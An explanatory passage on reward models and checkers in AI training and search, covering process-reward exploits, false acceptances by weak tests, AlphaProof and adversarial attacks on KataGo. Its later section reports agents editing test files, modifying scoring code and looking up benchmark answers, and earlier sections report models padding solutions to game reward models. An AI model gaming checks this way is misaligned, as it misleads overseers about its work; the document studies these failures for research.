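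The tasks were small, and VGB usually needed more computation than the simpler methods. In the three-symbol task with a trained value function, VGB came closer to the correct distribution than the method that never backtracks, especially for long strings. It also came closer to the correct distribution of lengths for Python test cases written by a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, though both methods produced about equally varied test cases. In completing strings of brackets, no competing method beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity. VGB also produced more coherent sentences without the letter "e", as rated by another language model.

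The researchers stopped each run at the first finished answer, which can bias the results in a way the theory doesn't cover. They didn't test VGB on mathematical reasoning, so it is unknown how many of the valid paths lost in Yu, Li and Wang's searches VGB would recover.

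## What happens when a model is trained against a process reward model?

Training against a process reward model (PRM) can make answers common that the original model almost never produced, which selecting among that model's samples can't do. Suppose a model adds a pointless check after 10% of its steps, and the PRM scores those checks highly. A 20-step solution with a check after every step has a probability of 0.1²⁰, so best-of-N sampling would never find one in practice. If training raises the rate of these checks to 90%, the probability becomes 12%. The model can learn the habit from solutions with only one or two checks, so it doesn't need to have written a solution with a check after every step before.

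Training with step rewards can also make rare good solutions common. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained this way solved hard problems that it couldn't solve before this training, even with a very large number of samples.

### How step scores enter an update

A common method of training is the *policy gradient*. The model writes a solution with steps a₁ to aₙ, and the PRM gives them scores r₁ to rₙ. In the standard version, the *return* of step t is the sum of its own score and all later ones:

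Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ.

The training program then adjusts the model's parameters θ by

η · Σ (Gₜ − b) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the model's probability of writing step aₜ after the text sₜ, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make that step more likely. The baseline b is a typical return, often an average over other solutions to the same problem, and η sets the size of the change. A step becomes more likely if its return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

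If all scores lie between 0 and 1, every extra step raises the return of the steps before it. A five-step solution scored 0.9 at each step has a return of 4.5, and twenty useless steps scored 0.3 each add another 6. Even an accurate PRM has this problem, because it gives high scores to correct steps even when they are unnecessary.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. When they added step scores from a process reward model (PRM) to the reward for a correct final answer, accuracy ended up lower than with the final-answer reward alone. The solutions grew longer and filled up with very short steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one example, asked to find a term of a number sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Establish formula" and "Solve" without calculating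 anything, and the PRM scored these above 0.9. The meaningless steps that followed scored between 0.1 and 0.2 each, but there were so many that the scores added up to about 146.

Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two changes to the rewards. The first, Clip, replaces each score r with min(r − c, 0) for a threshold c. At c = 0.7, a step with a score of 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and one with a score of 0.2 gets −0.5. Rewards are never above 0, so extra steps can't raise the total. The second, Delta, uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so the scores in between cancel in the total. They report that both changes stabilised training.

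### Padding under a sum, a mean and a minimum

Developers can also combine the step scores into a mean or a minimum, and this changes which exploits work. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, derive the effect of padding. Suppose a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and someone adds m steps with an average score of ū. The new average is (k · r̄ + m · ū)/(k + m), so the average changes by

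m/(k + m) · (ū − r̄).

Padding therefore raises the mean whenever the added steps score above the existing average. It can't raise the minimum, because the lowest-scoring step is still there. For example, take a solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and add four steps that score 0.95:

| | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solution | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| With four extra steps | 6.6 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

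To see how often this works on a real PRM, Shihab and Afrin edited correct solutions to GSM8K problems. Each edit made the final answer wrong, and most also added text, such as confident conclusions or steps presented as checks of the result. They searched over 45 edits of different kinds and sizes for each of 107 solutions, and counted an edit as an exploit if the PRM scored the wrong solution above the original.

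The search found 44 exploits when it used the mean of the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and one when it used the minimum. The largest exploit under the mean raised the score by 0.294. The 44 exploits came from about 17% of the problems, since several edits could succeed on the same solution.

A control experiment showed that the added text didn't have to be persuasive to produce exploits. Shihab and Afrin changed the last number in each solution and either added one of two kinds of neutral filler or corrupted the working without adding anything. All 47 exploits came from solutions with filler.

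Using the minimum step score gave less protection on the harder problems of MATH-500. The search found 41 exploits there with the mean and 19 with the minimum, although the largest gain in score fell from 0.232 to 0.020. The minimum can rise when an edit rewrites or removes the lowest-scoring step, or when the PRM gives a wrong step a high score. The exploits also depend on the PRM. Another model, from the RLHFlow project, gave hundreds of wrong solutions higher scores under both rules, but by at most 0.005.

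These experiments tested edits against a fixed PRM and did not train a generator. In training, scoring a solution by its lowest step score also creates an incentive to write fewer steps. If a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 2% of correct steps, the chance that a correct solution contains such a score is 10% with five steps and 45% with thirty.

### Credit according to the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) use the minimum step score in training. They give every step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the worst score, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get a return of 0 because they don't affect the minimum.

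Suppose a model writes two planning steps and then two faulty calculations, and the PRM gives wrong steps negative scores:

| Step | Score | Return with a sum | Return with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First planning step | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Second planning step | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| First calculation | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Second calculation | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Without the baseline, training on the sum makes planning more likely and calculation less likely. If the model stops after the plan, its total rises from 1.0 to 1.8. Cheng and colleagues saw models learn to do this, describing how to solve a problem without solving it. Training on the minimum makes both planning steps and the first calculation less likely. But the plan alone has a minimum of 0.9, so training on the minimum also rewards stopping early.

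In practice, they use a smooth version of the rule that multiplies each score by a weight

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then adds up the results as usual. With their setting of T = 0.1, the first calculation in the example gets 88% of the weight.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps. The table shows accuracy at the best saved checkpoint.

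| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Exact check of the final answer | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| PRM only | 48.3% | 45.4% |
| PRM, plus an exact check on 10% of problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

Training with the PRM matched training with exact checks, and it reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the steps. The paper reports an average of 49.3% for the PRM alone, but the five scores it lists average 48.3%. The combined reward's advantage comes almost entirely from AMC23, which has only 40 competition problems, so it is weak evidence that the combination is better in general.

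The run that used only the PRM failed at step 270, when the PRM's scores rose and the number of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every PRM-only experiment. The models ended up writing replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM scoring each step from the text so far, with no information about whether a solution will follow. A high score at an early checkpoint is therefore no reason to keep training, and a developer needs some problems with known answers to tell when to stop.

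Other exploits depended on details of the training program. The PRM treated the text between blank lines as one step. With one choice of baseline, solutions with more steps got lower returns, so the model learned to write whole solutions without a blank line, which counted as one step. In another run, which combined exact checks with doubled PRM rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions with correct final answers. Training collapsed within five updates. The PRM had not learned to penalise repetition, because its training data contained no such solutions.

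### High scores with hardly any correct answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. The PRM's scores were the only reward. The paper summarises the outcome as PRM scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two PRMs produced different results:

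| PRM | Score of a solution | PRM score reached | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Score of the last step | Above 0.8 | 3–4% at its highest |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Lowest step score | 1.0 within 100 updates | Fell to 0% |

With the Skywork PRM, the model wrote elaborate but wrong reasoning. With the Qwen PRM, it always wrote the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical error, so its lowest step score is high. Cheng and colleagues found the same weakness in training with the minimum step score.

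The low accuracy is hard to interpret because the problems may have been too difficult for the model. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% means about one correct answer. Tiwari and colleagues plot accuracy near zero throughout training but don't separately report the untrained model's accuracy. They also report no comparison run with an exact check, which might have failed too because the model would rarely have produced a correct solution to reward. The experiment does show that both PRMs gave high scores to worthless answers. Cheng and colleagues' run is better evidence that training against a PRM can damage a capable model, because their model solved many problems before its accuracy collapsed.

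To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues tested the trained model on AIME 2025 problems and rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, and rephrasing lowered the latter to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%,

which they attribute to style. The other 57% need not reflect better reasoning, because an exploit can lie in the content of a solution as well as in its wording.

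### Tests on edited solutions

Tiwari and colleagues also edited the text of existing solutions, or the question, and measured how the scores changed. These tests used the Qwen PRM and a larger Skywork PRM with 7 billion parameters.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
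| Add an unfounded assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Replace the question with a different one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Making a solution wordier or shorter, or reordering the text within a step, also had little effect. A good PRM should ignore such edits and give much lower scores when the solution no longer fits the question. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the PRMs detect fluent writing more than correct logic. The averages support this better for Skywork than for Qwen, which gave much lower scores after two of the four damaging edits. The paper is also inconsistent about the swapped questions. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalised them and Qwen mostly didn't, but Qwen's average score fell more in the table.

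Rephrasing barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions but lowered the average score of the trained model's solutions by 0.17. Although the two results come from Skywork PRMs of different sizes, they suggest that a PRM can look insensitive to style until training produces the particular style it overrates. Tiwari and colleagues also used the PRMs' gradients to search for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. This worked far better on the small Skywork PRM than on the two larger PRMs.

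### Rewards for progress

Setlur and colleagues reward each step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose the chance is 0.2 at the start, then 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 after each of four steps. If the reward for each step is the chance after it, the total is 2.4, or 1.4 without the two steps that changed nothing. If the reward is only the change, the total is 0.7 with or without those two steps. A good step is also rewarded when the solution later goes wrong, which encourages the model to keep trying promising beginnings.

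The chance of reaching a correct answer from a given step depends on which model continues the solution. Setlur and colleagues show that measuring progress with the model in training gives the same update as using final answers alone. They instead use a second model, the *prover*, which has to be good enough to benefit from a useful step but not so good that it succeeds regardless of the step.

One possible prover is the original model with K attempts at each continuation, which succeeds if at least one attempt does. Suppose the original model succeeds 2% of the time after a good step and 1% of the time after a bad one. With 16 attempts, the chances rise to 28% and 15%, so the two steps are easier to tell apart. With 1,000 attempts, both chances are practically 100% and the difference almost disappears.

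The update treats the reward for step a in state s as

Q(s, a) + α · A(s, a),

where Q is the trained model's own chance of success after the step, A is the change in the prover's chance, and α sets the weight of progress. A network called a *process advantage verifier* learns to predict A. In tests with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, Setlur and colleagues report over 6% higher accuracy than with a reward model that scores only the outcome, and 5 to 6 times better sample efficiency.

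Progress rewards remove the incentive to repeat steps only if the network's predictions are accurate. If the network predicts a small gain for a step that restates the problem, the model can still earn that reward many times by repeating the step.

### Where training has succeeded

Two PRMs with similar accuracy can behave very differently as rewards. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares a PRM trained on human labels with one trained without labels or known answers. Given several solutions at once, a language model estimated where the first error was in each, and the second PRM was trained on those estimates. Both PRMs were used as rewards in Cheng and colleagues' minimum-based method. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, and an asterisk marks results measured before reward hacking began.

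| Model trained | Exact check | PRM from human labels | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | Collapsed | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | Collapsed | 48.6%* |

Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training with the unsupervised PRM and showed no signs of reward hacking. This contradicts Cheng and colleagues' claim that reward hacking is inevitable when a PRM is the only reward, although longer training might still have produced it. Qwen2.5-7B, however, learned to exploit both PRMs.

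The paper doesn't show why the unsupervised PRM was more robust. Greater accuracy probably isn't the reason, because the two PRMs were about equally good at choosing among eight solutions, and the unsupervised one may be worse than the best supervised PRMs at locating errors. The PRM trained on human labels caused Qwen2.5-Math-7B to collapse in under 50 updates. Cheng and colleagues' PRM, trained on the same labels but built on a different model, lasted until step 270. So neither the labels nor the training method alone predicts how long a PRM will remain useful.

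Another approach is to use process rewards only early in training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes training a model to edit videos with a reward for the result and a process reward that encouraged it to inspect the video, reason and reflect. When the weight of the process reward stayed fixed, the process score kept rising after update 30 but the quality of the results fell. The model may have spent too many of its limited interactions on inspection and reflection. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. On one type of task, performance then improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 when training rewarded only the result.

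In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead alternate between updating the PRM and updating the model, and report better results than existing methods in mathematics and programming.

Information about large-scale use is limited. Gao, Xu and colleagues name the Qwen2.5-Math family and DeepSeekMath-7B-RL as models whose training included reinforcement learning with reward models. Cheng and colleagues say DeepSeek classed PRMs as an unsuccessful attempt for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, and also cite its report on the risk of reward hacking. DeepSeek trained the related R1-Zero with rule-based rewards, such as whether the final answer matched the known one. These examples date from 2024 and 2025 and don't show whether the leading models of 2026 use PRMs in training.

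## Does an exact final check remove the problem?

An exact final check keeps wrong candidates out of the result, but it can't bring back good candidates that the search has dropped. If the guide scores a wrong candidate too high, the search wastes time on it before the checker rejects it. If the guide scores a good candidate too low, the search may never submit it to the checker.

Testing every sample with an exact checker can greatly increase the success rate. In the earlier example, with one correct answer in 100 and one exploit in 1,000, best-of-N succeeded 72% of the time with about 240 samples and 0.7% with 5,000. With an exact checker, the success rate is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 91% with 240 samples and practically 100% with 5,000.

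That calculation assumes that the checker accepts all correct answers and nothing else. Real checkers apply a narrower rule:

- Answer matching compares the final answer with a known one. It ignores the reasoning, and it can't help with a problem whose answer nobody knows yet.
- Software tests run a program on a few chosen inputs. They give no information about its behaviour on other inputs.
- A proof checker verifies every step of a proof in a formal language. It can't tell whether the theorem is the one that someone wanted to prove.

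### A learned guide under a proof checker

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, adapts AlphaZero's method to search for proofs in the formal language Lean (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Each move is a *tactic*, a short command that changes what remains to be proved. Some tactics split the goal into several subgoals, and the proof is complete only when every subgoal is proved.

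A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of the proof. Its policy output suggests tactics, and its value output estimates T, the number of tactics still needed on the longest branch. The search uses AlphaZero's selection rule with

Q = γ^(T − 1),

where γ is a discount factor. With an invented γ of 0.9, a state that seems one tactic from the end has a Q of 1, and one that seems eleven tactics away has a Q of 0.35.

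The search will spend visits on a hopeless state that looks nearly finished, but this can't lead to a false proof. When the search finds a proof, the standard Lean program checks the whole proof again, and a further command confirms that it relies only on Lean's three usual axioms. The second check matters because the search, while working on one subgoal, temporarily uses a private axiom to mark the others as proved. A final proof that relied on that axiom would be worthless.

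Under-scoring can do more damage here than in chess. A chess program can list every legal move, but a tactic is a piece of text and there is no complete list. AlphaProof therefore samples some tactics from its policy at each state and considers only those. It samples more when

n ≤ C · N^α,

where n counts the earlier rounds of sampling at that state, N counts the visits, and C and α are constants. If the value output underrates a state, the search rarely visits it and so rarely samples new tactics there. The tactic that would finish the proof may never enter the tree.

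Training doesn't automatically correct such errors. AlphaProof learns from the proofs and disproofs it finds and from some human proofs, and it discards its failed attempts. If the search keeps missing a certain kind of proof, the training data will contain few examples of it. AlphaProof partly compensates by raising a problem's search budget after each failure, up to a limit, but it also lowers the priority of problems it repeatedly fails to solve.

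Hubert and colleagues tested the system on 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 189 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

| Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
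| 500 TPU days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

For the last two rows, a language model generated hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, and AlphaProof trained on them before trying the original again. More computation improved results throughout, without the decline seen in best-of-N with a learned reward model. But 360 times as much search added only about 11 percentage points in each competition.

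How many problems a search could solve also depended on the quality of the network guiding it. After its main training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of the IMO problems with only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions of the network couldn't reach that rate even with far more search, although Lean checked their proofs too.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, with two to three days of extra training for each. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. We can't tell from such a failure whether the guide passed over a feasible proof or whether every proof would have needed far more search than the budget allowed.

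### The formal statement must match the problem

Lean checks a proof only against the theorem as written, and someone first has to translate the original problem into a formal statement. Hubert and colleagues trained a language model to do this and used it to turn about a million problems into 80 million formal statements. Experts reviewed its translations of 50 IMO problems and found 60% correct overall, with 81% correct in algebra and 33% in combinatorics.

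A mistranslation does little harm in training, because AlphaProof can still practise on a statement that differs from the original, but it matters when somebody wants the original problem solved. Suppose a problem concerns a positive number x, and the translation requires x to be both above and below 0. No such number exists, so every conclusion about it follows, and Lean will accept a very short proof. Hubert and colleagues found and corrected statements with contradictory assumptions in miniF2F, a public collection of competition problems.

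A mistranslation can also turn a true theorem into a false formal statement, which the search can't prove however good its guide is. Hubert and colleagues found disprovable statements in miniF2F as well.

For the 2024 IMO, experts translated the problems by hand. Their first attempts to translate one combinatorics problem failed for a whole day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated three of the five problems, the same three that AlphaProof later solved.

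Some of the problems asked for an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, as well as a proof. A language model proposed 500 answers to each, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them with up to ten minutes of search per answer. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% to the second, but only 7% to the sixth. AlphaProof could waste time trying to prove the wrong answers that survived, but it couldn't produce a valid proof of one. Two mathematicians marked the finished proofs by the competition's rules and gave them full points.

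### How false acceptances limit repeated sampling

Suppose a program draws samples until the checker accepts one. Each sample is correct with probability p, and a wrong sample passes with probability f. If the checker accepts every correct sample, an attempt has three possible results:

- The checker accepts a correct answer, with probability p.
- The checker accepts a wrong answer, with probability (1 − p) · f.
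- The checker rejects the answer and the program tries again.

The odds are the same on every attempt, so the share of accepted answers that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) · f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts make the program more likely to return an answer, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

| Chance that a sample is correct (p) | Accepted answers that are correct, f = 2% | Accepted answers that are correct, f = 0.1% |
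|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 85% | 99% |
| 1% | 34% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 50% |

A checker that works well on easy problems can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, which are the problems that need many samples. At p = 1%, the checker must pass no more than about one in 10,000 wrong answers for 99% of accepted answers to be right.

In mathematics, f depends partly on the form of the answer. If "correct" means that the reasoning is sound, a random guess passes half the time on a yes-or-no question and one time in 1,000 when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Flawed reasoning of the kind the Qwen team found can reach the right answer more often than a random guess.

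### What weak software tests let through

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured false acceptances in programming using HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems that each have an extended version with many more tests. They treated the original tests as the checker and counted a solution as correct only if it also passed the extended ones.

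One problem was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program returned them but cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

Weaker models produced such solutions more often, which limits the accuracy they can reach by resampling. If 80% of a weak model's accepted solutions are correct and a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, the weak model can't match it, however many samples it draws. Stroebl and colleagues found several models in this position relative to GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems, more than a tenth of the accepted solutions were wrong.

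Across a set of problems, accepted solutions also become less reliable as the program makes more attempts. The formula holds for one problem at a time, but easy problems usually produce an accepted solution early, and most of the later attempts go to hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B:

- 58% of the problems are easy, and an attempt at one is correct 87% of the time.
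- 42% are hard, and an attempt is correct 13% of the time.
- The tests accept every correct solution and 25% of the wrong ones.

By the formula, 96% of accepted solutions to easy problems are correct, but only 37% of those to hard problems. The overall results are:

| Attempts allowed | Problems with a correct solution accepted | Problems with a wrong solution accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
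| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 44.9 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 47.2 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 46.1 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 43.4 |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 43.2 |

The share of problems solved never falls with more attempts, because the search stops at the first accepted solution. But if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the best limit is one, and if it does ten times as much, it's better not to use the model at all.

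Real samples gave similar results. In one comparison of four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, when the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for every model. With smaller penalties, the best limit was much higher for some models, because their false acceptances grew more slowly with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain this difference. The models and problems are simple by current standards, so the ceilings are out of date, but the formula still applies.

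### Tests that reject correct solutions

Stroebl and colleagues consider wrongly rejected solutions less serious, because the program can keep sampling until the checker accepts a correct one. If the checker accepts only a fraction c of correct solutions, the accepted share that is correct becomes

p · c / (p · c + (1 − p) · f).

If no wrong solutions pass the check (f = 0), rejecting half of the correct ones (c = 1/2) only doubles the expected number of attempts. If 2% of wrong solutions pass (f = 2%) and 1% of attempts are correct (p = 1%), it also lowers the share of accepted solutions that are correct from 34% to 20%, because wrong solutions still pass as often as before.

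If c = 0 on a particular problem, more samples can't help. Stroebl and colleagues say it is unclear whether such problems arise in practice. Their experiments couldn't settle the question because the researchers left out 43 problems on which some solutions passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. The remaining problems showed no false rejections.

Later evidence suggests that false rejection is a problem in larger programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a fault in an existing program. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. The rate is probably lower among the other tasks, which models failed less often.

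The audit also found that some of the tasks were in leading models' training data. The two faults can reinforce each other. If a test checks for a detail missing from the task description, a model that has memorized the original fix may pass while a model that solves the task independently fails. Training on such a test would reward memorization and give the independent solution the same score as a useless one.

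### Agents that interfere with the check

So far we have treated f as fixed for a given generator and checker, but it can rise if the generator learns what passes. An *agent*, a language model that can run commands and edit files, may also be able to change the checker. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that the evaluation organisation METR saw models modify tests or scoring code, or find the stored answer, often successfully. In a Scale AI evaluation, models looked up benchmark answers online, and blocking the site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered their performance by about 15%.

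For *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks that make such cheating easy. An agent can write a program that just stores the expected outputs, or it can edit the test files. They looked for cheating with hidden tests, a language model judge, and a check for changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. Writing more tests may therefore be a poor way to catch an agent that is gaming the existing ones.

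Some agents cheat much more often than others. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with an evaluation function. The rate of cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and depended strongly on post-training. R1-Zero was trained with rule-based rewards, so an exact reward in training evidently doesn't prevent cheating.

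Newer models differ even more in tests by the security company Gray Swan. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, citing a TechCrunch report, gives cheating rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates can't be compared directly with Thaman's because the scenarios differ. They also measure behaviour where the scoring has a gap, so they don't show how often the models cheat in ordinary work.

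If a model can't solve a problem at all, it can pass only by cheating, so every success that training reinforces is an exploit. Very hard tasks with weak tests are therefore particularly risky to train on.

### Can training with exact checks find new solutions?

Even a perfect checker can only reward solutions that the generator produces. If all the samples for a problem fail, they all get the same reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. Researchers therefore disagree about whether training with exact checks gives a model new abilities or only raises the frequency of solutions it could already produce.

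The usual test compares coverage before and after training. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, average success rises from 15.5% to 47.5%. With 500 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the trained models did better with few samples, but the base models overtook them with many. They concluded that the training they studied mostly favoured lines of reasoning the base model could already produce, and that it reduced the range of problems the model could solve. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could extend that range.

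Researchers at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles, and penalized its KL divergence from a reference model that they periodically replaced. The trained model solved some tasks on which the base model failed at every sample count tested. The two results are compatible because *ProRL* trained for longer and on tasks that the base model was less good at.

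Neither experiment can prove that a solution was absent from the base model. If the base model produces a solution once in 100,000 attempts, 256 samples will miss it 99.7% of the time. Training can still reach that solution in stages, by first making its individual steps more common. The training runs against process reward models built up bad habits in the same way.

Later tests have supported both sides. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that training gave models access to some new solutions, but that with many samples they generally lost more correct solutions than they gained. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to the measure, because answer matching also counts lucky answers, which become more likely with more samples. When the researchers also required sound reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead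 with many samples. But they used a language model to judge the reasoning, so their result depends on another imperfect verifier.

AlphaProof avoids this difficulty because Lean doesn't accept a lucky answer without a proof. Its final network solved problems that earlier versions couldn't solve even with far more search, so training with an exact checker extended what it could do with a realistic amount of search. No finite test can determine whether the earlier versions would have found the same proofs with unlimited search.

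## Can a guide be repaired with what the search finds?

A guide's mistakes can become training data once someone has found them. The usual repair is a loop:

1. Run a search that favours the guide's high scores.
2. Label what it finds with a more trustworthy signal, such as the result of a finished game, an exact checker or a person's judgement.
3. Retrain the guide on these examples, along with ordinary ones so that it keeps its general accuracy.
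4. Search again with the new guide.

This loop corrects over-scoring much more easily than under-scoring. Exploits rank at the top of the results, so labelling a few of the top results is often enough to find one. Good candidates that the search dropped aren't in the results. Suppose a beam search drops 9,000 partial solutions, of which 90 could have led to a correct answer. Labels on the finished answers give no information about those 90. The program would have to complete a random sample of the dropped solutions, and it would need about 300 for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 90.

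If nearly all the new examples are exploits, repair may also teach the guide to under-score good candidates that resemble them.

### KataGo after the ring attack

AlphaZero trains its value network on what its search finds, by labeling the positions it reaches in self-play with the results of the games. Positions that self-play doesn't reach get no labels, and KataGo's self-play games seldom contained the ring-shaped groups that it misjudged. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack already under way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that this share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other versions of the attack.

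By May 2023, KataGo almost always beat the original attacker. It won all 50 games when searching with 32 visits per move. Even without search, it won 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to the attack project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, using about half as much computation as its original training had taken. It began to win again, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way. Later attackers also beat later versions of KataGo:

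| KataGo network | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 97% | 4,096 |
| May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| May 2023 | 17.5% | 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | 27% | 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by FAR.AI. The figures for 100,000 visits come from only 40 games. The attackers differ from row to row, so the rise from 27% to 56% may reflect a better attacker rather than a weaker KataGo. The table does show that about a year and a half of training on ring positions did not remove the blind spot.

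Tseng and colleagues found another weakness, the *gift attack*. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input marks which moves the repetition rule forbids. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did less well against longer searches.

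### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer used few ring positions because he also wanted to keep it strong in normal games. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive repair, starting from the 2022 network. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, then trained the attacker against the new network.

With 16 or more visits, each new network usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier attackers. But the last attacker won 42% of games against the last network at 65,536 visits. Every attacker in the series used rings, which varied in size, position and the stones inside them. A person would find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but what the networks learned about one didn't transfer well to the next.

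An attacker trained alongside the defence might miss other weaknesses, so Tseng and colleagues trained another against the final network. They started it from an early version of the original attacker that didn't yet use rings. It still discovered a ring attack, and won 81% of games with KataGo at 512 visits. It passed a 60% win rate at 256 visits sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the unrepaired KataGo. At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4% of games, and more training stopped helping. The original attacker had quickly become effective against longer searches, so the repair made the attack harder when KataGo searched more.

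Training this separate attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the final network, and the last attacker in the series took 26%. These percentages are low partly because they count KataGo's original training as part of the defence. Within the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much computation as the repairs. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack takes little computation, and that the slow part is finding enough different attacks to train on.

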